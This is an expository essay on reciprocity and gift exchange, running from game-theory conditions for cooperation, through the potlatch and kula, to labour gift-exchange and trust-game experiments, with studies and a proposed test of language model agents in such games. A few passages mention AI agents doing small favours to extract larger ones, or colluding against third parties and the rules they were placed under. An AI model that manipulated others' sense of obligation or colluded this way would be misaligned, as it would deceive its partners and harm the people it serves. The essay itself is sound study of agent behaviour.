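# Reciprocity and Gift Exchange Among Language Model Agents

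## What reciprocity is and when it sustains cooperation

Reciprocity means returning help for help and harm for harm, even when doing so means giving something up. It is one of the main ways people cooperate when no contract or authority makes them. A neighbour who lent out a ladder last month can expect to borrow a drill this month, while one who never lends will eventually find that nobody lends to him. Biologists, economists and sociologists have studied reciprocity for decades. More recently, researchers have put language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) in the same situations, giving them something to share and a partner to share it with.

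The sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960), in *The Norm of Reciprocity*, distinguished three easily confused meanings of reciprocity. It can be a pattern of exchange in which each party's giving depends on the other's, a popular belief that favours come back, or a moral norm. A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people expect one another to follow and that they enforce. Two traders may exchange favours for years because both benefit, and neither would blame the other for stopping. If the norm applied to them, stopping would be wrong. Gouldner's norm requires people to help those who have helped them and not to injure them. He supposed that nearly every moral code contains it (the obligation to return gifts is one form). The norm also makes exchange easier to begin, since a person who expects the other side to feel obliged has less reason to hesitate about giving first.

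### Agents and their strategies

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, here mostly giving, withholding and sending messages. The model only produces text, so the surrounding program describes the situation in a prompt, reads the chosen action from the reply, carries it out, and includes the result in the next prompt. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built agents of this kind for a game of giving. Each agent received a fixed opening text with the rules and an instruction to pursue its own long-term gain. At every turn, the program also supplied the agent's memory of its own encounters and a public log of what others had written about one another.

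In game theory, a strategy is a complete specification of what a player does in any situation that might arise. Axelrod (1984) pointed out in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that a strategy need not be planned. It may be a habit, a rule of thumb or an instinct, and even bacteria can have one. Researchers can therefore study how a language model plays without settling whether it intends anything. The model's strategy comes from its training, which leaves tendencies that carry over from one conversation to the next, from its prompt, and from the record of past rounds that the program shows it. An agent that never sees what its partner did cannot return a favour, even if its training has inclined it to do so.

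The division between training and prompt affects what an experiment can establish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a firm. It is told to get a good deal, its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and neither aim is scored. Most laboratory games do use a score, and in many the agent is told to maximise it. Such games can show that models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but they provide much less evidence of how the models would treat one another without that instruction.

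### Two games

In the donor game, one player (the donor) can pay a cost c to give another player (the recipient) a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. Players usually meet a new partner each round, so the recipient has no chance to repay. If b = 2 and c = 1, each act of help leaves the group one unit richer but the donor one unit poorer, so a donor who considers only the current round will refuse.

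If two players choose at the same time whether to donate to each other, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means giving up 1 so that the other player receives 2, and defecting means keeping the 1.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A defects** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (2 rather than 1) or defects (0 rather than −1). The same is true for B, so if both follow their own interest, each gets 0, although each could have had 1 if both had cooperated. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when a player's payoff is highest for exploiting a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited. Mutual cooperation must also give the players more than taking turns exploiting each other would. Axelrod's payoffs for the four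 outcomes, in the same order, are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Repeating the game does not sustain cooperation if the players know which round is the last. Cooperating in that round cannot affect later play, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove an equivalent result for the donor game, that self-interested players who know the final round refuse to donate in every round, even if everyone can see all past actions.

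### The chance of meeting again

Reciprocity can sustain cooperation when neither side knows which interaction will be the last. *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), by the biologist Robert Trivers, gives a general model of how natural selection can favour costly help and work against cheaters who take it and give nothing back. This is called direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me or so that you will help me later.

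The condition under which it can hold takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w that the same two players meet again, and that one of them helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other did last. By refusing once, the other player saves c today. If they do meet again, it also loses the benefit b that it would have received next time, an expected loss of w × b. Helping is the better choice when that loss is larger than the saving:

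w × b > c, or w > c/b

Adding up the payoffs from all rounds gives the same answer. Mutual help brings each player b − c in every round, and each round counts w times as much as the one before, so the total is (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always refuses gets b once and nothing afterwards. Mutual help is worth more than refusing exactly when w is greater than c/b.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is one half. If the chance of another meeting is 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 1/0.2 = 5, while refusing is worth 2. If the chance is 0.3, cooperation is worth only about 1.4, which is less than refusing. At exactly one half, both are worth 2.

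Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, states the rule as a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, because the best reply to a partner who always refuses is to refuse, however long the relationship. In experiments with language models, the prompt often sets w, so an agent that reads that it is in round ten of ten has, by this calculation, no reason to help.

### The chance of being known

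People often help others who will never be able to repay them. Under indirect reciprocity, I help you because you helped others, and others will help me because I helped you. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled this with the donor game and a public score for each player. Everyone starts at zero, gains a point for helping and loses a point for refusing. Each player has a threshold and helps only those whose score reaches it.

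Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose that donors help everyone except those whom they know to have refused. Now compare two players who each act as donor once and as recipient once. The one who helps pays c and receives b, a total of b − c. The one who refuses pays nothing, but receives help only from a donor who does not know its record, which is worth b × (1 − q) on average. Helping pays better when

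b − c > b × (1 − q), or q > c/b

With b = 2 and c = 1, the helper nets 1. If donors know the record 80 per cent of the time, the refuser gets 0.4. If they know it only 30 per cent of the time, the refuser gets 1.4, more than the helper. The threshold is again one half. This simplified calculation omits the early rounds, in which a refuser has no bad record yet, and assumes the game lasts long enough for a record to matter. Zhu and colleagues analyse a game with no end in which everyone's full history is public, and there the same ratio sets how much players must value the future for cooperation to be possible. The condition is the same when players learn of one another's conduct only through public gossip, but they point out that universal refusal is also an equilibrium in that version, so meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation.

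Nowak and Sigmund's simulations show how such cooperation can fail. In one run, 100 players with mixed thresholds had about two and a half interactions each per generation, and successful strategies left more offspring. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score had not fallen below zero. When Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional random changes of strategy, however, the population cycled. Players who helped everybody spread by chance among the discriminating players, because the two behave alike in a cooperative population. Once these unconditional helpers were common, defectors could exploit them and spread, until discriminating players drove the defectors out again.

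### Tit-for-tat, conditional cooperation and punishment

The copying strategy in the derivation above is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then does what the partner did in the previous round. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the fourteen entries and won. It won again in a second tournament with sixty-two entries, although all the entrants had seen the earlier results. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defects first, answers a defection at once, forgives afterwards, and is easy for a partner to understand.

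Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two may go on punishing each other for a long time. Nowak describes a more generous variant that overlooks a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is half the time when b = 2 and c = 1. Another strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move if that move went well and changes it otherwise. It is better than tit-for-tat at maintaining existing cooperation but worse at starting cooperation among defectors.

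Tit-for-tat players belong to a wider class, conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do. They face a harder problem in groups. In a public goods game, members pay into a pool that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. With four players and a doubled pool, each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the person who paid it, so each player gains by leaving the paying to others. A conditional cooperator who notices a free-rider can stop contributing, but this hurts the other contributors just as much. Costly punishment (paying to reduce another player's payoff) can target the free-rider alone, but because it costs the punisher, each member is tempted to leave it to someone else.

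None of these devices guarantees a good result for anyone outside the group. Anagnou and Salge, citing Boyd and Richerson, note that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences. Axelrod describes two firms that each keep prices high, at the customer's expense, because they expect the other to do the same. Cooperation that harms a third party, or breaks the rules the agents were placed under, is collusion.

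### Four explanations for an act of help

An agent may help its partner for reasons other than reciprocity. It may be generous to everyone, or it may favour its own kind. Among animals that means relatives, and among language model agents it perhaps means copies of the same model, or anything that reads as machine-written. (The biologist W. D. Hamilton's parallel rule for relatives is that relatedness must exceed c/b.) The agent may also calculate that helping now will bring in more later. In a friendly game between similar partners, all these motives can produce the same behaviour as reciprocity, so an experimenter has to change the conditions to tell them apart.

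| Explanation | The partner's record turns from helpful to unhelpful | The partner's identity changes, the record does not | Last round, nobody will find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Help stops | No change | Help continues towards a partner who has helped |
| Unconditional generosity | Help continues | No change | Help continues |
| Favouring one's own kind | Help continues | Help follows identity | Help continues towards its own kind |
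| Calculated self-interest | Help stops if the record predicts a poorer return | No change, unless identity predicts the return | Help stops |

Changing the record separates reciprocity from generosity and favouritism, and changing the identity separates favouritism from generosity. The unobserved last round separates calculated self-interest from the other three. This is the most important test for reciprocity, because both c/b conditions imply that a purely selfish player would often return favours anyway.

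Stevens and Duque (2016) recount an experiment with flycatchers, which join their neighbours in attacking owls. Experimenters gave each of 32 pairs one set of neighbours that had helped it before and one that had not, then put owls near both sets. Thirty pairs went to the neighbours that had helped, two stayed at their nest, and none went to the neighbours that had not. This comparison rules out indiscriminate generosity but not self-interest in the evolutionary sense, since neighbours that have helped once are worth keeping.

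Language models have already produced more than one of these patterns. In games run by Zhu and colleagues, reasoning models (trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer) tended to help when a good reputation would benefit them and to withhold help when they could get nothing in return, which looks like calculation. Chat models often helped even when they could not gain from it, which looks more like generosity. But the prompt had told all the models to pursue their own gain, so the reasoning models may have just been better at following instructions.

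Language model agents are trained on human writing, which is full of people returning favours and describing these games, so an agent may play tit-for-tat by imitating its training text, with no norm at work among the agents. Anagnou and Salge propose a test: remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the group was maintaining it. If it persists and the group never maintained it, the agents may be reproducing a human regularity that people once enforced among themselves. They add that the evidence has to come from actions, because a model may apologise for a defection, promise to do better, and defect again.

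### Three questions for every case

An agent returns favours as people do only if its help rises and falls with what its partner has done, roughly as people's help does in the same game. A high rate of cooperation is not enough to show this.

An agent can use others' sense of obligation for gain. Gouldner thought the norm of reciprocity gives confidence to whoever moves first, but that confidence also allows abuse. An agent can do a small, unrequested favour to extract a larger one, or keep taking help for as long as its partner trusts it to repay. The sign of such abuse is that the agent stops giving once it has received the return.

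An agent may stop returning favours where people would not. The obvious places to check are a final round and dealings with a partner who can no longer be of use. This requires a human comparison, because people do not apply the norm of reciprocity everywhere either. Gouldner held that it cannot apply in full to children, old people, or people with mental or physical disabilities, so an agent that insisted on repayment from someone unable to give it would also be departing from human practice.

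## Competitive giving: the potlatch and the kula

The potlatch is a feast at which Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America give property to their guests. The kula is an exchange of shell ornaments among islanders east of New Guinea. Anthropologists treat both as standard examples of gift exchange, in which the giver expects a return that no contract fixes or enforces. In the potlatch, hosts also compete for rank. Unlike the good reputation that sustains indirect reciprocity, top rank cannot be held by everyone. A host who wants to rise may therefore turn to competitive giving, trying to give more than a rival can return.

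### What a potlatch host gave and got back

*Banned Practice* (Willmore, 2022) reprints several reports by the anthropologist Franz Boas, including one from 1897 on the Kwakiutl of Vancouver Island (now usually called the Kwakwaka'wakw). The Kwakiutl counted wealth in woollen blankets worth 50 cents each. Someone who borrowed five blankets returned six after a few months, seven after six months, or ten after a year or more. Boas thought that potlatch gifts worked in much the same way and described the potlatch as an interest-bearing investment. A guest could not refuse a gift and later owed twice its value.

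Boas describes a boy's first distribution, made at the age of ten or twelve. The boy borrows 100 blankets, which he must repay with 200 after a year, and gives them away within his own tribe. When other members hold their own distributions, they give him three times what he gave them, so he has 300. He lends these out and has about 400 by the end of the year. He repays his lenders at a public festival and may then give property away to earn a potlatch name and take over his father's seat in the tribe.

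Adults could use gifts to attack a rival. The Kwakiutl word for one kind of distribution means "flattening", because the amount of property flattened the rival's name. A host could also pile up blankets in front of a rival, who had to put an equal number on top before accepting them. The rival then took the whole pile and had to repay it with 100 per cent interest.

The largest transfers involved coppers, engraved metal plates that worked like high-value banknotes. In the winter of 1894–95, a Kwakiutl chief bought one from a rival tribe and opened with 1,000 blankets. The rival tribe's chiefs asked in turn for 200, 400 and 1,000 more, and he met each demand. When the seller accepted 4,000, the buyer complained that the seller had agreed too soon and must think poorly of him, then added another 200. By custom, the seller had to distribute the blankets among his own people the next day, paying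 old debts first.

People who could not keep up lost standing. If nobody in a tribe could afford a copper that a rival offered for sale, the whole tribe's name lost prestige. A man with poor credit could pawn his own name, which he then could not use for a year. He received 30 blankets and owed 100. The Kwakiutl called this "selling a slave". Among the neighbouring Bella Coola (Nuxalk), a dead man's heirs took over his potlatch debts. Hosts there also sometimes destroyed property, which nobody had to repay, solely to raise their own position.

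### What circulated in the kula

In the kula, necklaces of red shell travelled clockwise around a ring of islands and white armshells travelled the other way. Malinowski (1920), in *Kula; the Circulating Exchange of Valuables*, reported that a man could exchange them only with fixed partners, to whom he also owed hospitality and protection. An old chief might have about a hundred partners to the south and as many to the north and east, while a young commoner had only a few. The partnerships lasted for life, a rule Malinowski later gave as "once in the Kula, always in the Kula" in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922).

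A typical exchange began when a man gave armshells to a partner who had sailed in from another island. A year or so later, the man visited his partner and received a necklace of equal value. If the partner had none good enough, the partner gave a smaller necklace as a token of good faith. The first man repaid it with small armshells, and the partner still owed him a necklace equal in value to the original armshells.

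Nobody could strictly enforce this equivalence. Malinowski thought the main pressure came from the belief that generosity was the highest virtue and meanness a disgrace, although quarrels and even feuds still broke out. A man who kept an ornament for more than a year or two risked a reputation for stinginess, and some districts were notorious for being "slow" and "hard". Even so, holding an ornament for a time brought fame. The best pieces had names and histories, and their holders displayed them and told how they had obtained them. Partners competed to receive such a piece next, offering pigs, yams and ceremonial axe blades. The return for an ornament was supposed to match it, whereas a potlatch return had to exceed the original gift.

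### Obligation and delay

The French sociologist Marcel Mauss drew on both institutions for a general account of gifts. In *Essay on the Gift*, Mauss (1923) wrote that such exchanges are "voluntary in appearance" but in fact strictly obligatory. EBSCO's summary of the essay lists three obligations: to give gifts, to receive them and to repay them. The potlatch had all three. A boy could not take his father's seat without giving gifts, a guest could not refuse them, and a debtor who failed to repay lost his name or its prestige.

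*The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (Diau, 2025) summarises the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's division of reciprocity into three kinds, based on what people expect back. Generalised reciprocity is open-ended giving among kin, balanced reciprocity is a delayed return of equal value among peers, and negative reciprocity is opportunism among strangers. The kula is balanced, but the potlatch fits less well because the return had to exceed the original gift, and a host could gain if his rival failed to make it. Sahlins's scheme also makes artificial agents harder to judge, since an agent that gives freely to copies of itself and drives hard bargains with strangers would be following a recognisable human pattern.

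The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu emphasised the delay between a gift and its return. If a guest hands back an identical blanket at once, the two people are where they started, and the guest has in effect refused the gift. A delay leaves the guest in debt and the host unsure whether a return will come. Alam, Hillebrandt and Schillo (2005), in *Sociological Implications of Gift Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, quote Bourdieu's remark that one can always decline to reply, or put it off and keep the other party waiting. *The Kula Ring* (2020) makes the same distinction for the islanders, who never returned a kula gift on the spot and had a separate word, *gimwali*, for ordinary trade. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no such delay, so experimenters studying gifts have to let the players move in turn.

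Alam and colleagues also quote the sociologist Peter Blau, who held that the return for a favour must stay unspecified because naming it in advance turns the favour into a bargain. By that standard, a potlatch gift made at a known 100 per cent interest looks much like a loan. The main difference was the penalty for failing to repay, which was damage to the debtor's reputation.

### Objections to Mauss

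Mauss explained the obligation to return gifts partly by the *hau*, a Maori term that he took to mean a spirit in the gift that remains part of its first owner. His main evidence was a single statement by a Maori elder, Tamati Ranapiri, who gave the example of a man who gives a valuable to a second man, who passes it to a third. When the third man later gives something in return, the second must hand it to the first, because it is the *hau* of the original gift. Raymond Firth objected that Mauss had read his own theory into this passage. Sahlins pointed out that the example would not need a third man if the *hau* were a spirit trying to return to its owner. He took *hau* here to mean the gift's yield, which the second man has no right to keep. These criticisms weaken Mauss's explanation of the obligation much more than his description of it. Boas and Malinowski recorded obligations to return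 gifts on opposite sides of the Pacific, and in their accounts rivalry, credit and shame are enough to explain them.

Other critics doubt that the obligation to reciprocate is general. Alain Testart wrote a chapter on its "uncertainties" for *Marcel Mauss*, edited by James and Allen (1998). *Emergence of economic and social disparities through competitive gift-giving* (Itao and Kaneko, 2023) notes that people who share food or give to charity may gain a reputation without putting anyone in debt, and that some societies accept a failure to reciprocate when giver and receiver differ greatly in power. A defender of Mauss can answer that an obligation may be real even if no court would enforce it, as with Gouldner's norm. But the defender then has to show that people who do not return gifts suffer some penalty, such as blame or lost rank.

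The most extravagant potlatches also belonged to a colonial economy. Most of our detailed knowledge of the potlatch comes from the area around Fort Rupert between 1849 and 1925. Introduced diseases had killed much of the population, and commoners began to claim titles previously closed to them. Aristocrats gave more to stay ahead, and factory-made trade goods made this possible. Boas's informants told him that bravery had once counted too, but now "rivals fight with property only". Canada banned the potlatch from 1885 to 1951, so many of the accounts date from a time when officials and missionaries were trying to end it.

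The ceremony is much older. Archaeologists have found possible evidence of it at a site in Alaska about 1,000 years old, and before colonisation, hosts gave fish oil, canoes and slaves. The objection therefore applies mainly to the scale. The 4,200 blankets paid for one copper are a poor measure of how much people normally give for rank, and we should not expect artificial agents to match that amount.

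### Large gifts as signals of means

According to the theory of costly signalling, a large gift is more believable evidence of wealth than a claim to be rich, because a poorer person could not afford to give it. Boas similarly wrote that buying a copper brings distinction because it proves that the buyer can assemble a vast amount of property.

A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose that a gift of size g earns a rank worth R, and that nobody returns the gift. A rich host gives from his own stock, at a cost of g. A poor host has to borrow at the Kwakiutl rate of 100 per cent a year, so the same gift costs him 2g. The gift distinguishes them if it is worthwhile for the rich host only:

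g < R < 2g

If the rank is worth 15 and the gift is 10, the rich host gains 5 and the poor host loses 5, so only the rich host gives. If the rank is worth 25, both gain from giving 10, so the gift no longer shows who is rich. It would have to be larger than 12.5 to deter the poor host. Gifts therefore have to grow when rank becomes more valuable or when poorer hosts can obtain goods more cheaply, which fits the inflation of potlatch gifts in the nineteenth century.

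The buyer of a copper relied on loans from his tribe, and a Bella Coola host could borrow part of what he gave away. A large potlatch therefore signaled both the host's own wealth and how much other people were willing to lend him.

Another possible reason for helping is to gain status. A person who gives for status cares who is watching and may choose a recipient who has never helped anyone.

### When the returns outgrow the income

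Suppose that A gives B 10 units, and that each return must be 20 per cent larger than the gift before it, as in Boas's short loans of five blankets for six. The returns are 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 and so on. After n returns, the gift has grown to

10 × 1.2ⁿ

If each player has an income of 50 per round and uses up whatever it receives, the players can make the eighth return (43.0) but not the ninth (51.6). Doubling the income to 100 only delays failure until the thirteenth return. At 100 per cent interest, a player with an income of 50 fails at the third return, which is 80.

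Blankets last, however, so a player can pass on the ones it has received and take only the extra 20 per cent from its income. That extra amount first exceeds 50 at the nineteenth return. Savings would delay the failure further, but a sum that grows by a fixed percentage eventually exceeds any fixed income. One player then owes more than it can return, and if that failure lowers its rank, the other player has won.

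Itao and Kaneko simulated what this does to a whole society. In their model, 100 individuals repeatedly give all their wealth to someone, produce a little more, and return what they received with interest. Those who cannot pay hand over everything they produce and make no gifts until they have cleared the debt. An individual's reputation depends on how many gifts and returns they have made, and a gift keeps counting for as long as the recipient is in debt. The outcome depends on the interest rate multiplied by the average number of rounds in a lifetime. Wealth becomes strongly unequal when this product passes about 0.25, and reputation becomes strongly unequal when it passes about 1. At 20 per cent interest, these thresholds correspond to average lifetimes of 1.25 and 5 rounds. At a product of around 3,000, a single "monarch" emerges and nearly everyone else falls into debt.

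Kato, Miyakoshi and colleagues (2025), in *Market, power, gift, and concession economies*, used a different network model and found that gift exchange leads to an equal economy. The two results are compatible, because Itao and Kaneko's society also stays fairly equal when interest is low and gifts are rare. In their model, individuals always obey the rule to give and return, so it can show what follows from the norm but not whether anyone would choose to keep it.

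### What agents would need

A creditor must be able to find the debtor later, so each agent must keep one identity from round to round. The Kwakiutl could pawn a name because it belonged to one person and others recognised it. An agent that receives a new label every round, or shares a label with other copies, has no such name to pawn.

The agents also need memory. Diau proposes that reciprocal exchange requires three capacities: recognising individual partners, updating an estimate of whether each will return a favour, and tracking what they give up and get back. Diau thinks simple memory stores and prompts could supply all three, though the proposal is theoretical. It also covers only exchange between pairs, whereas competitive giving requires an audience. At the copper sale, men from three tribes tallied the blankets, setting aside two stones for every twenty, so that nobody could dispute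 the total afterwards.

Giving must also use up something the agent needs for its own task, such as paid searches or computing time. A language model loses nothing by writing that it gives away 1,000 blankets, and a gift that takes nothing from the giver can't show whether the giver is rich or poor. Finally, the rank must be worth having. Potlatch titles carried rights to hunting, fishing and berry-picking grounds. For an agent, the equivalent might be first choice of tasks or control over a shared budget.

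### Systems built so far

Researchers were programming gift economies well before language models existed. In *The creation of a reputation in an artificial society*, Rouchier, O'Connor and Bousquet (2001) gave each agent a motive for prestige and a motive for sharing, whose values always added up to 10. In a published commentary, Gannon (2001) described the model as a society of 50 members meant to mimic the potlatch. No elite formed when the prestige motive was fixed at 5 or below. At 6 to 8, with a high setting for a second variable called esteem, some agents stayed in the top ranks for 500 steps or more. Because the researchers programmed the desire for prestige into the agents, the result shows the consequences of that desire but does not explain its origin.

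Alam and colleagues added gift exchange to a market in which software agents bid for tasks and could pass them on to one another as gifts. Some agents sought only profit, while others looked for partners who also gave gifts. Following Bourdieu, the researchers required a return gift to differ in value from the original and to come some time later. They hypothesised that profit-seekers would do worse as gift-givers became more common, and that weaker agents would give heavily to win allies, even at an early loss. Their scenarios included an alliance between two providers, a split between gift-givers and profit-seekers, and a market that kept its hierarchy. Because the agents followed rules for when and to whom to give, they could not have invented or abandoned gift-giving.

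The first language models used in this field were a pair named CALLON and MAUSS. Sheldon and Kumar (2024), in *Economic Anthropology in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, left CALLON with its standard training and trained MAUSS further on works of economic anthropology, especially studies of the kula and of Balinese water temples. They then asked both models about climate change and sustainable development. CALLON's answers emphasized the fragility of non-market economies and used the language of personal choice, while MAUSS's answers emphasized the adaptability of these economies and placed more value on work that sustains a community. Sheldon and Kumar call the two "toy models" and warn against treating the answers as claims about real people. The comparison shows that training can change how a model describes gift economies. Neither model had anything to give away, so the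 comparison does not show whether MAUSS would be more generous, or more competitive, than CALLON.

### A test of giving for rank

None of these systems had language model agents give in order to gain rank. An experiment could set this up with eight agents that keep their names and memories for an unknown number of rounds. Each agent would work on its own scored task and regularly receive credits to spend on searches that improve its score. It could also give credits to any other agent, and a public record would list every gift. Every few rounds, the agents would vote privately for a leader, who would have first choice of the next tasks.

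The experimenter should not automatically make the largest donor the leader, because agents would then be trading gifts for the position. A vote may also be a returned favour, or the influence a donor hoped to gain by giving, so votes from agents that received nothing from the donor are a better measure of the donor's rank. Changing one condition at a time would help separate the motives.

| Change | Giving for rank | Direct reciprocity | Unconditional generosity |
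|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recipient learns of a gift | Gifts shrink | No change | No change |
| The leader loses first choice of tasks | Gifts shrink, unless the title itself is attractive | No change | No change |
| The recipient can never repay | Gifts continue if others are watching | Gifts shrink | No change |
| A rival makes a larger gift to someone else | The next gift grows | No change | No change |

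The last change comes closest to the potlatch. Agents are competing if they increase their gifts after a rival gives, and if they favour recipients close to them in rank over those with the fewest credits. The prompt should avoid the words "potlatch" and "gift economy", since a model trained on Boas could imitate the behaviour he describes. Some runs should also omit any instruction to maximise the score or win the vote. People playing the same game for money would show how much competition to expect.

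## Wages, effort and trust: gift-exchange and trust games

An employer pays workers for their effort, but a contract can specify the wage far more precisely than the effort. It can require a cleaner to work from eight until four, but it cannot easily specify how carefully. Economists have studied in laboratories and in real jobs how workers use this freedom, and their results provide a human benchmark for language model agents.

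### High wages as gifts

The economist George Akerlof (1982) proposed in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* that workers share a norm about what counts as a fair day's work, and that a firm may pay more than the market wage to raise that norm. The firm gives its workers more than they could earn elsewhere, and they give more effort than its minimum standard requires. In the standard economic model, by contrast, workers do the minimum and firms pay the market-clearing wage, at which the number of people who want jobs equals the number of jobs on offer.

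Akerlof used this idea to explain why some people cannot find work at the going wage. At the higher wage, more people want jobs than firms will hire, but firms do not cut pay because they would lose the extra effort.

A rival theory also predicts that well-paid workers try harder, but out of self-interest, because they have more to lose if the firm dismisses them. To separate the two theories, an experimenter has to remove any chance that workers will benefit later from the effort they make now.

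### A laboratory labour market

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, set up a small market to test Akerlof's idea. Employers called out wages and workers accepted or ignored them. Each hired worker then chose how much effort to give, and gained nothing by giving more than the minimum. There were more workers than jobs, so competition should have driven wages down. (The players actually traded an abstract good with a price and a quality, but the incentives are those of a job.)

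The same economists give the payoffs for a similar market in a later paper, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*. In labour terms they are:

worker's payoff = p − f − c(e)

employer's payoff = (v − p) × e

Here p is the wage, e is the worker's effort, f is the worker's fixed cost of taking the job, and v is a constant that sets how much effort is worth to the employer. The cost of effort, c(e), is zero at minimum effort and rises more and more steeply as effort increases. A selfish worker therefore gives the minimum effort at any wage. A selfish employer expects this and, when there are more workers than jobs, offers no more than f.

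To see what a gift changes, suppose that v is 100, f is 20, the minimum effort is 0.1, and an effort of 0.4 costs the worker 5. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| | Employer gets | Worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 20, effort 0.1 (selfish prediction) | 8 | 0 |
| Pay 60, effort 0.1 (worker keeps the gift) | 4 | 40 |
| Pay 60, effort 0.4 (worker returns the gift) | 16 | 35 |

The employer and the worker both do better in the last row than in the first, but the worker does best in the middle row. A higher wage benefits the employer only if effort rises enough with it. At a wage of 60, effort must exceed 0.2, since (100 − 60) × 0.2 = 8, and at a wage of 80 it must exceed 0.4.

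*Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (Gneezy and List, 2006) reports that most employers in the 1993 experiment offered more than the market-clearing wage, sometimes more than twice as much. Workers responded with enough extra effort, on average, to make the high wages profitable. Even after twelve trading periods, average pay had not fallen to the level predicted for purely self-interested players.

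Employers might have paid well because they were generous or because workers would have refused insulting offers. To test this, Fehr and colleagues had the same buyers in their 1998 experiment also trade under rules in which the experimenters fixed the quality of the good. Buyers then pushed prices down towards the sellers' cost. They paid more than twice that cost when sellers could choose the quality, evidently because they expected higher quality in return. Traders could not build reputations, so sellers who delivered high quality were not doing so to win future sales.

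The remaining alternative to reciprocity is that workers return part of a high wage because they dislike being much richer than the employer. In the table above, a worker who keeps the whole gift ends up with 40 and the employer with 4. Setting the wage by rolling a die would separate the two motives, because a high wage would no longer be a favour to repay, but a worker who wants to reduce inequality should still respond to it.

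Many people do not return the gift at all. Tagiew and Ignatov (2014), in *Reciprocity in Gift-Exchange-Games*, reanalysed an experiment by Gächter and colleagues with 123 participants at the University of Nottingham. One employer could give £1.60 to either or both of two workers. Each worker could give back £1, £2 or £3, at a cost of half that amount. Employers made the gift in 37 per cent of cases. Workers who could not see what the other worker had done returned something in 46 per cent of decisions after a gift and 20 per cent without one. The paper's counts imply an average return of about 84p after a gift and 23p without one, so a £1.60 gift brought the employer only about 61p more, less than it cost.

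### Extra effort that faded within hours

Workers in these games choose their effort by writing down a number. Gneezy and List tested whether people doing real work would respond the same way, and for how long. They hired 19 students to enter a library's books into a database for six hours. Posters had promised $12 an hour, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. After explaining the task, the researchers told nine of them that they would earn $20 an hour instead.

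In the first 90 minutes the better-paid students entered an average of 51.7 books each, and the others 40.7. In the remaining four and a half hours the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. A second experiment, with 23 students raising money door to door, produced a similar pattern. Before lunch, those who unexpectedly received $20 an hour instead of $10 collected $11.00 an hour, compared with $6.40 for the others. After lunch they collected $7.03 an hour, and the others $6.63.

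The students knew that the work was a single job, so fear of dismissal cannot explain their extra effort early on. Gneezy and List suggest that people react emotionally to a pleasant surprise and then get used to it. The gift did not pay for itself even in the first 90 minutes, when each book cost the employer about 58 cents in wages at the higher rate and 44 cents at the lower one.

These groups were small, and other economists have since observed effort rising with pay in field experiments, so the results do not show that gift exchange always fades. But they do show that a single round can capture a first reaction that would not last. The same caution applies to experiments in which a language model plays a game once and researchers then clear its memory.

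### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reduced the problem to a two-move game. A sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender may pass on any part of it, the experimenters triple that amount, and the receiver may return any amount. The players are anonymous and meet only once, so neither can build a reputation or threaten the other.

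Thirty of the 32 senders sent something, and the average was $5.16 (Futility Closet, *The Trust Game*, 2021). A selfish sender would have sent nothing, expecting a selfish receiver to keep everything. The amount sent is tripled, so the sender breaks even if the receiver returns a third of the tripled amount. On average, receivers returned less than that. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that senders lost money in the original experiment and in many later ones.

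People keep sending money in the trust game even though it is a poor investment, so some of them may simply be giving it away. To find out how many, researchers compare the trust game with a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other cannot respond. From such comparisons, Dufwenberg and Gneezy, and separately Cox, attribute only a small part of the money that players send and return to expected repayment or reciprocity. Berg and colleagues were more confident about reciprocity, concluding that it is a basic element of human behaviour.

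A generous average return is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity. It is better to test whether receivers return more when senders send them more. But a receiver who always returns a quarter of what he holds will also return more dollars after a larger transfer, even though he ignores how generous the sender was. The most convincing sign of reciprocity is that receivers return a larger *share* when they are sent more.

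### Language models as senders and receivers

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, applied this test to ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini). They ran the games between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results are dated, but they show how much generosity and reciprocity can differ.

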